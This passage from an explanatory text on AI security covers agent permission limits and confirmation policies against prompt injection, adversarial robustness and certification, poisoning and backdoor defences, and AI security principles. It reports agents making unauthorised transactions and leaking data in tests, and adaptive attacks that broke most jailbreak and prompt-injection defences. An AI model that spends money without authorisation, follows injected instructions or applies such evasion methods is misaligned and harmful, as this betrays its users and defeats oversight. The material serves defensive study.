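According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That is the main argument for limiting an agent's permissions. If an agent has no access to a bank account, no wording can make it spend the money there. Ordinary software outside the model enforces this limit, so the protection doesn't depend on how often attacks on the model succeed. But it is hard to find every route an attack could take. An agent that can't send email, for example, may still be able to leak data through a web form. Limits also make an assistant less useful, since people often want one because it can read and answer their messages.

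Requiring human confirmation lets an agent keep a permission but makes it ask before using it. OpenAI tested a policy on when its agents should pause for approval, such as before certain purchases. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data was about the same (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The tasks used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions rather than injections, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks.

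The policy is also text in the model's input, so an injected instruction could cause the agent to pay without asking the user. Software that blocks every payment until the user approves it would prevent this. The user would still have to notice that a payment was wrong, which is harder when the agent's explanation draws on the attacker's text.

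## Robustness: what defences guarantee and what they cost

Software that blocks payments until the user approves them works no matter how badly the model behaves. Other defences are meant to make the model itself robust, so that it keeps giving correct outputs under a stated set of changes to its inputs or data. Robustness therefore depends on the threat model, and the claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it specifies one, such as any change of up to 0.03 in each pixel value.

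A spam filter that labels 99% of ordinary mail correctly is accurate, but it isn't robust if any scam can get past it by including the word "meeting" twice. It is reliable if it stays that accurate from day to day, and resilient if its operator can restore a clean copy soon after an attack. Security covers every way an outsider could do harm, including stolen passwords, so a robust filter on an unprotected server isn't secure.

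Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to another. A classifier that withstands changes of 0.03 in every pixel value may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker turns some pixels from black to white. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2023 benchmark that ran nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, on 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by the worst result across all the attacks.

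### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against evasion, trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in S]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The developer then looks for parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training examples.

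In practice, a program alternates between attacking the model and updating it. It takes a small batch of images and runs projected gradient descent on each, using the model's current parameters. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered images. It has to run the attack again for the next batch, because changes that caused errors with the old parameters may not cause errors with the new ones.

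Adversarial training can make a linear classifier stop using an input value that helps it classify ordinary inputs. Suppose the value averages 0.01 above its midpoint for one label and 0.01 below it for the other. A weight of size w on that value adds an average of 0.01w to the correct label's score, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 can subtract 0.02w. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero.

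The repeated attacks also slow training. Training the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared with people took three attack steps per image, and so about four gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes this extra computation as an obstacle to using the method on larger models and datasets.

### The best results and the accuracy they cost

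RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories. ImageNet has a thousand categories and larger pictures, and its test uses half the budget. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after the attacks.

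| Test and model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best robust model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, highest AutoAttack score | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026, and the ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published that July. *VanillaBench* reports that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. All the accuracy figures under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. Even at these upper limits, the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of the images under a budget that allows only small changes.

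The best robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, which scores 99.50%. The first and third rows differ by only about one percentage point in ordinary accuracy, but the robust model is a much larger network than the undefended one, and its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images.

Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust models on four of the leaderboard's tests. On average, the robust models scored between 7.7 and 29.5 points below the best ordinary model, depending on the test. Part of that gap exists because many robust models use older or weaker network designs. Compared with ordinary models of exactly the same design, they scored between 4.0 and 14.0 points lower on average, with the largest gap on CIFAR-100. This is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial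 training, though Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the models and took the ordinary models' accuracies from sources that may have used different training methods.

The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on how developers use the robust model. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, scores 83.08% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 41.80% under attack, according to RobustBench. That is almost eight points higher than the top-ranked model on unaltered images and less than one point lower under attack.

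### Randomised smoothing

A model's score under attack depends on which attacks someone has tried, whereas certified robustness covers every attack within stated limits. Randomised smoothing, one of the main ways to obtain it, turns any classifier into a new, "smoothed" one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each, runs the original classifier on them all and returns the most common label.

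The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label after any change whose ℓ2 size is less than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

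Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof finds the worst case among all classifiers that give 90% of the noisy copies the same label, A. Cohen and colleagues showed that a change does the most damage if the boundary between A and the other label is flat and at right angles to the change. A change of size d then moves the cloud of noisy copies d/σ standard deviations towards the boundary. The share labelled A falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the area of the bell curve below z. With σ = 0.5, a change of d = 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%. The share reaches 50% at d = 0.64, which is the guaranteed radius R. Since no classifier with these probabilities can do worse, the guarantee holds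 for any network. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from a sample, so every certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while labelling one without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds. Using fewer copies reduces the largest radius that can be certified. If σ is 0.5 and all the copies get the same label, that radius is 0.75 with 100 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000.

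More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had ordinary accuracy of 67%, and it labelled 49% of pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and the classifier labelled 12% of pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

These radii are small compared with the changes that RobustBench allows. An attacker who shifts all 150,528 values of a colour photograph by 4/255 makes a change of ℓ2 size 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, so covering that change would require a σ of 1.6, more than one and a half times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures can tolerate more noise before people stop recognising them, but noise this strong would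 hide the content of almost any picture.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another type of certificate relies on a limit on how quickly a model's score can change. Suppose a change of ℓ2 size d can never move the score by more than K × d, where K is called a Lipschitz constant. A score of s then keeps its sign under any change smaller than |s|/K. The linear classifier with a thousand weights of 0.02 has a K of 0.63, so its score of 0.3 was safe from any change smaller than 0.47. The attack that flipped its label moved every value by 0.02, which is a change of size 0.63 and therefore above that limit.

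Multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper limit on K, but this limit may be far too high. Ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024, even if no input comes close to it. Designers therefore build networks from layers that never enlarge a change. Most earlier networks of this type had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion, with certified accuracy on ImageNet up to eight points higher than before.

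These certificates hold with certainty rather than high probability, and they take less computation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared the two methods on one network that labels every pixel. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to give a better guarantee than the built-in limit, and by then it took about 2,000 times as long per image. Smoothing, however, works with any existing model. The two methods are closely related, since *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability cannot change faster than 1/σ, whatever the original network does.

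*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images almost ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network. That could make smoothing practical for more uses. However, the result presumably depends on how accurate the approximation is, whereas the original proof requires no assumptions about the network.

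### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest input with a different label, not whether the label is correct, so a classifier that labelled every picture a cat would get a certificate for every picture.

An input that has already been attacked can also receive a robustness certificate. If an attacker has altered a stop sign so that the model labels it a speed limit sign, the certificate may guarantee that further small changes won't restore the correct label. The guarantee helps the defender only if the certified image was clean and the model labelled it correctly. Researchers know whether both are true in published tests, but the operator of a deployed model usually doesn't.

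Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing how large a change has to be to fool the model, and that users who trust the word "guaranteed" may drop other protections. Most certificates don't cover rotating or shifting an image, which can change pixel values a lot even when people barely notice it. The software used to verify networks can also be wrong. Talluri cites a test that exposed bugs in three established programs.

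A certificate still rules out a whole class of attacks if a camera system receives clean images and an attacker can make only small changes to them. It is much less useful when the attacker writes the whole input, as a phisher does, because there is no clean original to measure changes against.

### Defences against poisoning

Data cleaning removes suspicious examples before training, such as outliers or examples whose labels disagree with those of similar ones. The attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues got past such defences by making the poisoned points look normal. Cleaning can also discard a lot of good data. Suppose 1,000 of a million examples are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but also rejects 2% of the genuine ones. It removes 900 poisoned examples and about 20,000 genuine ones, and leaves 100 poisoned ones in the data.

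Provenance records show where each example came from, when the developer collected it and who labelled it. Once someone finds a poisoned example, the developer can look up everything else from the same source and retrain without it. Without such records, the developer may have to discard the whole dataset or guess which examples to remove. The records don't detect poison, though, and a web page can be false even if its record is accurate.

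Backdoor detection examines the finished model. For each label, one method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a trigger. The method is better suited to triggers like a sticker on a road sign than to triggers like a programming style, which isn't a small pattern that someone could add to any input.

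*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead uses voting to give a guarantee. It splits the training data into k groups, trains a separate model on each and returns the label with the most votes. A hash of each example's contents decides its group, so an attacker who adds one example affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "cat" over "dog". Each poisoned sample can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead by two. After 19 poisoned samples, "cat" still wins by at least 51 to 49. A twentieth could make it 50 to 50, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one group and the altered version may appear in another. "Cat" is therefore guaranteed to win against only nine altered examples.

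The gibberish backdoor was planted with 250 poisoned documents. An attacker with that many poisoned samples could cut the winning label's lead by 500 votes, so the label would need a lead of more than 500 to be sure of winning. That takes at least 501 models if they all agree, or 1,000 models if they vote 751 to 249. Dividing 260 billion training tokens among 1,000 language models would leave each with 260 million, less than a twentieth of what the smallest models in the backdoor experiment received.

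Levine and Feizi's results show the same problem with images. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct label.

| Training images | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
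| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | Not reached |

Voting works well for digit recognition because a model can learn to read digits from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, adding models made the guarantee worse, because each learned so little that they no longer agreed. The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 392 flipped labels, and ordinary accuracy was 89.02%.

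The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, provided that the trigger would have no effect on a model trained on clean data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only some fixed multiple of N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

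### Why defences fail against adaptive attacks

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues did the same to 13 published defences in 2020. Many of the defences had seemed strong because their designers had tested them with attacks made for undefended models. Adaptive attacks are instead designed for a specific defence. If a detector screens a classifier's inputs, for example, the attacker can search for an input that fools both.

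Some defences make adversarial examples harder to find but don't remove them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An adaptive attacker can instead compute the gradient as though the rounding step were absent, then test the result on the real system. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and Talluri reports that it caused seven defences to fail in 2018.

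A recent example from the RobustBench leaderboard is MeanSparse, which adds a step that suppresses small variations in a robust network's internal values. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that accounted for the extra step lowered this to 73.10%, and the model is now second. Bunzel's ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be too high as well. Another defence on the list fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

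RobustBench argues that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, and that a fixed test can still give a mostly accurate estimate of robustness if it excludes certain types of model. It treats fixed tests and adaptive attacks as complementary. The fixed test has improved on earlier evaluations. According to Talluri, AutoAttack was run on more than 50 defences and lowered the reported robustness of all but one, often by over ten points.

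In 2025, researchers found a similar problem in diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of the generator's random outputs. Talluri reports that the robustness of these defences collapsed once both errors were corrected, even with a majority vote over several purified copies.

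*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended adaptive testing to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but in the new tests the rate was above 90% for most of them. The automated attacks all followed the same loop, in which a program proposes texts, scores how well each works against the defence, and uses the best to propose more.

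Two of the defences added wording to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. It also got past three filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time.

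Keeping a defence secret gave only partial protection. One defence runs an agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action again, since the action must then have come from the text the agent was reading. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how this defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

People were even better than the automated search at finding attacks. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on each task. With image classifiers, by contrast, a gradient attack that needs little compute usually does better than any human. Language models are harder to test because no program yet reliably finds the worst case.

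These rates don't describe the models of late 2026, which are much more resistant to prompt injection. But Gray Swan's benchmark, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use, is closer to the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticise than to an adaptive attack.

Agents that browse the web have had less adaptive testing. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes earlier tests of these agents' defences as limited in scope. Its attacker shows the agent a pop-up and a page whose purpose is disguised, then uses the agent's responses to revise them over up to ten rounds. It adapts the attack to each defence separately, so a defence can't score well merely because the attack was designed for a different one.

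### Trade-offs and the case for security without proof

In some settings, no training method can avoid the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved this in 2019 for an artificial dataset with one strong clue and many faint ones. Suppose the strong clue is right 90% of the time and the attacker can't change it. The faint clues together are almost always right, but the attacker can reverse them all. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy must follow the faint clues in at least nine out of ten cases where they disagree with the strong one. When the attacker reverses the faint clues, they disagree with the strong one in most cases, so the classifier is right at most 9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 90% of the time with or without an attack.

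Real photographs may be different. People recognise them accurately and aren't fooled by small changes, so it must be possible to do both, at least for human brains. Progress on RobustBench since Mądry and colleagues' model also shows that part of the early loss came from poor training. But the theorem explains why a developer can't simply add robustness to a model that gets its last few points of accuracy from clues an attacker can reverse.

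The average loss can also hide unfairness. If a face recognition system loses five points of accuracy overall, every user might lose five, or a tenth of the users might lose fifty. RobustBench's single average for each model can't distinguish between these cases. Poisoning defences can also be unfair to small groups, whose genuine data can look like outliers. If a million training emails include 1,000 in a rare dialect, a strict filter may remove them. If a defence instead splits the data among 1,000 models that vote, each model would get about one such email, and the vote would reflect almost nothing about the dialect.

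Those who doubt the need for proof can point out that most ordinary security doesn't have one either. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. The fact that phishers crop logos suggests that many real attacks are unsophisticated. Spam filters are likewise useful without a certificate covering every possible email.

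It is hard to know how much protection an unproven defence gives. Encryption is rarely proved secure in an absolute sense, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't deserve the same trust if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. They set out to learn whether defences could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

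For many defenders, the cost of an attack matters more than its success rate. If an attack costs $1,000 to develop and a successful scam earns $100, the defence may be good enough, no matter how often the attack works in a laboratory. But if the same text works on 1,000 people's agents, the cost falls to $1 per victim. A useful test would therefore measure how often an attack succeeds, how much it costs to find, and how many other systems it works on.

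## Security as a principle: what it means and why so many documents include it

Since 2016, governments, companies and civil society groups have published hundreds of documents that set out principles for AI, and most of these documents call for security. An AI principle is a short statement of what people who build or use AI should aim for, such as treating people fairly, or what they should avoid. It usually doesn't specify how to follow it, how to check whether people do, or what happens to those who don't.

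### Safety, security and security by design

As principles, safety means that a system works properly without causing unintended harm, and security means that it resists outside threats. A car that misses a stop sign because the sun is low has a safety failure, while one that misses it because someone has put a sticker on the sign has a security failure, although the crash may be the same. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a commentary from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that poor digital security can make cars and home appliances unsafe.

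Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that people often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, which causes confusion. The difference matters for testing. More test drives will eventually include an accidental hazard such as a low sun, but an attacker with a sticker can look for whatever the test drives left out.

The threat has to come from outside the system, but it can come from inside the company, since an employee can also tamper with a model. *Security*, a draft glossary entry from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, lists the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data and functions as needing protection. These correspond closely to the attackers' goals in NIST's classification.

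Security by design means building in protection from the start. For example, a developer can withhold the power to make payments from an email assistant, rather than add a filter after the first theft.

### How many documents include it

The best-known count, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), compared 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. One theme, safety and security, appeared in 81% of the documents. Security appeared in 67% and safety in 61%, so at least 17 of the 36 documents covered both.

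Most authors asked for security only in general terms. The more specific ones wanted developers to test how well systems withstand attacks, share information about vulnerabilities and protect personal data, for example by removing names. Only three of the 36 documents (8%) included security by design. Others may have had the same idea without using the phrase, but the low figure fits a wider pattern in which authors agree on the goal and say little about how to reach it.

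Two earlier studies got similar totals. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 documents, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 21.

| Study | Category that includes security | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| *The Ethics of AI Ethics* | Safety, cybersecurity | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Jobin and colleagues | Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 of 84 (71%) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | Safety and security | 29 of 36 (81%) |
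| Fjeld and colleagues | Security alone | 24 of 36 (67%) |

The agreement between these figures is partly a coincidence, because the categories differ so much. Jobin and colleagues put security in the same category as "harm", "precaution" and "prevention", so a document that called only for harmless AI would count. Their sources most often mentioned the harms of discrimination, loss of privacy and bodily injury, with malicious hacking as a more specific concern. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), which covers 200 documents from 37 countries, merges security with reliability, safety and trustworthiness.

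Governments also group the principles in ways that change their meaning. A table in *Never trust, always verify* (2022) shows that Australia, India and New South Wales pair security with privacy, while Australia and India pair safety with reliability. Next to "privacy", "security" suggests protecting stored personal data more than resisting attacks such as stickers on road signs. The counts don't show how many authors had attacks on models in mind.

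Security is less prominent in reviews of the wider literature. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025) reports that researchers often address privacy but discuss security less. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) cites an analysis of 70 guidelines in which transparency, privacy and accountability were the dominant principles.

The organisations that write these documents borrow from each other, so the documents aren't independent endorsements of security. The G20 countries' principles of June 2019, for example, came from a text that the OECD had adopted the month before. The documents also come from a limited part of the world. The United States and Britain produced over a third of those that Jobin and colleagues studied, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

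Still, the idea has lasted. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, listed "secure" as one of three qualities AI should have, alongside "trustworthy" and "reliable".

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. Forty-seven jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse its principles, according to OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The current version, from May 2024, asks for AI systems that are "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks.

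The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. This helps when a model fails to resist an attack, because an operator can limit the damage by switching off the compromised agent even if every filter has failed.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI distinguishes safety from security more clearly. It defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". It also goes further than the OECD by calling for both kinds of risk to be "prevented and eliminated". No known defence can do that for evasion or prompt injection, so the OECD's standard of unreasonable risk is more realistic, though someone still has to decide which risks are reasonable.

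Neither text is binding law. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that governments should do their best to carry out.

### Different authors, different reasons

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, scored 112 documents on 25 topics to look for differences behind the apparent consensus. Public bodies had written 54, companies 26 and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 32. They found that safety and reliability was among the five most prominent topics overall, and that all three sectors treated those five as important.

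NGOs paid more attention than companies to misuse and hostile use, the topic closest to deliberate attacks. Companies gave relatively high priority to trust and to problems that seem to have technical solutions, while public bodies stressed jobs and economic growth. More than half of the public bodies' documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with a third of the NGOs' and a fifth of the companies'. Length may explain part of that gap, since company documents averaged 14 pages and the others around 40.

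Governments have an interest in national defence, since a hostile state could attack the AI that an army or a power grid relies on. They also want people to adopt AI. The OECD recommendation calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and expresses the hope that trustworthiness will help products compete.

A company needs customers willing to hand over their data, and a stolen model may represent years of investment. Promising security may also help the company argue that it can regulate itself. Civil society groups, including consumer organisations, are more concerned with people's rights. A leak can expose the medical or financial records of someone who never chose to use the system. Schiff and colleagues caution that they can't prove any author's motives from the documents.

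These reasons all support security, but of different things. If a thief copies a model's parameters, the company loses its investment and the government may worry about where the copy ends up, but the theft doesn't necessarily expose any customer's data. Copying customers' conversations harms the customers and leaves the model intact. A general principle of security doesn't help a company decide which of these weaknesses to fix if it can afford to fix only one.

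### Do the other principles depend on security?

There is a better argument for security as a shared principle than the number of documents that mention it. It doesn't require the authors to have the same motives:

1. Privacy, fairness and safety are promises about how a system will behave.
2. The evidence for these promises comes from tests in which nobody is interfering.
3. An attacker can make the system behave in ways that those tests didn't cover.
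4. So the promises hold only where the system is secure.

Suppose a test in March finds that the spam filter blocks 2% of legitimate English mail and 2% of legitimate Portuguese mail. The rival then poisons the training data with Portuguese spam, and after retraining in April the filter blocks 20% of legitimate Portuguese mail. The March test was accurate, but it no longer describes the filter in use. Someone who cares only about fairness therefore has a reason to care about security.

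The same is true of privacy and safety. A company may show that its email assistant never discloses messages in ordinary use, but an injected instruction can still make the assistant forward them to a stranger.

These principles are only partly promises about a system's behaviour. A company that sells its users' messages has broken a promise about privacy without any attack. Fairness includes whether people can appeal against a decision, and accountability is mostly about what people and organisations do. Security can't provide any of this, so the argument applies only to the parts of each principle that depend on what the model outputs or does.

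The claim about evidence is right for ordinary tests of accuracy and fairness. Gray Swan's benchmark, which measures how agents behave under attack, is one of the exceptions. But such exceptions are themselves tests of security, so they support the argument.

Backdoors, small perturbations and prompt injection all bear out the claim about attackers, though none of them gives an agent permissions it doesn't have.

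The conclusion is too strong as it stands, because a promise about averages can survive a few attacks. Let e be a system's error rate without an attack, a its error rate under attack, and q the share of cases that someone attacks. The overall error rate is

(1 − q)e + qa

A system that attackers mostly ignore can perform fairly close to what was promised without being secure. If the error rate is 1% on ordinary cases (e) and 90% on attacked cases (a), attacks on one case in a thousand raise the overall error rate only to 1.09%, while attacks on one case in twenty raise it to 5.45%.

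Average accuracy can mislead because attackers choose their cases. If a bank's fraud detector fails on 90% of disguised frauds and those are 0.1% of all payments, its overall accuracy will look excellent even though it is failing at its main job. A defensible conclusion is that tests without an attacker justify promises only about conditions without an attacker, and that a broader promise also needs evidence about security.

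### Objections to the argument

One objection is that few people have a motive to attack most AI systems. A program that sorts one family's holiday photos is an unlikely target, and the known phishing cases suggest that real attackers rarely use sophisticated methods. Demanding the same protection for every system would waste money that could go towards making systems fairer or more accurate.

This is a good reason to vary the amount of protection, and the OECD's commentary notes that some uses of AI require a higher standard than others. It is a weaker reason to ignore security altogether, because motives change. A shop's recommendation system may attract no attackers until sellers realise how much a higher ranking is worth. Many harmless-looking products also use the same few models. Someone who poisons a popular open-weight model, or sends an email containing a prompt injection to thousands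 of inboxes, doesn't need a motive to attack any particular user.

Another objection is that security is a means and not a value. People want privacy and safety for their own sake, but they want a secure fraud detector because they don't want to lose money. Jobin and colleagues discuss a similar view of transparency, in which it is a "proethical condition" that can help or hinder other principles rather than an ethical principle in itself.

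UNESCO's recommendation partly supports the objection. It names four values, such as human dignity and the flourishing of the environment, and lists security among the principles that put them into practice. But it also describes all its values and principles as desirable in themselves. The OECD goes further by including security in a list of human rights.

The disagreement is partly about two meanings of "security". The security of a person, meaning freedom from violence or fear, is plausibly a value in its own right, unlike the security of a computer system. Many documents switch from one meaning to the other without saying so. Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital government office, promises in its *AI Principles* that AI systems "will be safe, secure and controllable by humans", and then explains this first in terms of the safety and security of people.

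The objection is correct for AI systems, since a system's security is worth no more than the purpose it serves. But the principle is still useful, because a means can be easier to agree on than an end. A bank that wants profits and a campaigner who wants privacy can both support protecting the same database.

The third objection, that the wording is too general to check, is harder to answer. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack. The OECD's text gives no way to decide whether that classifier is "robust", because it doesn't specify an attacker, a limit on changes to the input, or an acceptable failure rate.

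Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked companies against such wording in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments to the US government between July 2023 and July 2024, including one on protecting the parameters of unreleased models. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, largely because the wording was ambiguous.

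The companies' average score for protecting model parameters was 17%, the lowest for any commitment, and 11 companies scored zero. An outsider therefore couldn't tell a company that had kept its promise from one that hadn't. The low scores don't prove that the models were unprotected, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and some of them hardly developed models at all.

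Defenders of general principles can reply that the principles are meant to give lawmakers and engineers a shared goal, not something to check systems against. Lawmakers and engineers can then add the details for each kind of system. Forty-seven jurisdictions would probably not have agreed on a perturbation budget, and a number chosen in 2019 would not apply to agents that read email.

That reply works only if somebody adds them. Jobin and colleagues described a gap between principles and practice in 2019, and in 2026 Crichton, Reddy and Ji were still writing a guide, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, to help organisations turn high-level goals into working practice. UNESCO asks governments to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but that phrase doesn't mention security. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its exact goal and what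 evidence would show that a company has met it. For evasion, that would mean a threat model with a required success rate. Some binding laws and technical standards are now meant to supply such details, as the next section explains.

### Who is more secure when protesters can't hide?

Suppose the police film a demonstration and use face recognition to list everyone there. Some protesters wear patterned glasses, like the ones Sharif and colleagues printed, to fool the system. The police ask their supplier for help, and the supplier trains the model on pictures of people in such glasses until the glasses no longer fool it.

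Wearing the glasses is an adversarial attack, even when it is done for a good cause, and the supplier has made the system more robust against it. Anyone who applied only the security principle would have to count that change as an improvement.

The police are now more secure in one sense, because they can rely on their list. So is anyone the old system might have confused with a disguised protester, such as a shop assistant whom the model named because of the protester's glasses. The protesters are less secure, because they can no longer attend without being identified. If the government punishes its critics, they may lose their jobs or their freedom.

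Another way of protecting the same system would help the protesters. If the police encrypt the list and limit who can open it, a hostile group can't steal it and find their homes. So two improvements to the security of one system can have opposite effects on the same people. It is better to ask what the protection covers, whom it guards against, and who benefits than to ask whether the system is secure.

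UNESCO and the OECD both intend the security principle to be read together with their other principles. UNESCO says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance and that any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate. The OECD asks governments to treat its principles "as a whole", and another of them covers freedom, privacy and democratic values. On this reading, an AI system used for mass surveillance is unacceptable however robust it is, and making it more robust makes matters worse.

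The police may answer that they are only looking for a few people who attacked a shop, not conducting mass surveillance. If the system searched only for those suspects and discarded every other face, the case for robustness would be much stronger, since without it the suspects could escape by buying a pair of glasses. But the technical work would be the same as for mass surveillance. The supplier can't build a model that resists disguises only when the police have a good reason to use it, and a later government could use the same cameras to list everyone.

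This also limits the argument that other principles depend on security. Security makes a system more likely to do what its operator intends. That supports the other principles when the operator intends to respect people's rights, but otherwise a weakness in the system may be the only protection people have.

### Conflicts with openness, disclosure and privacy

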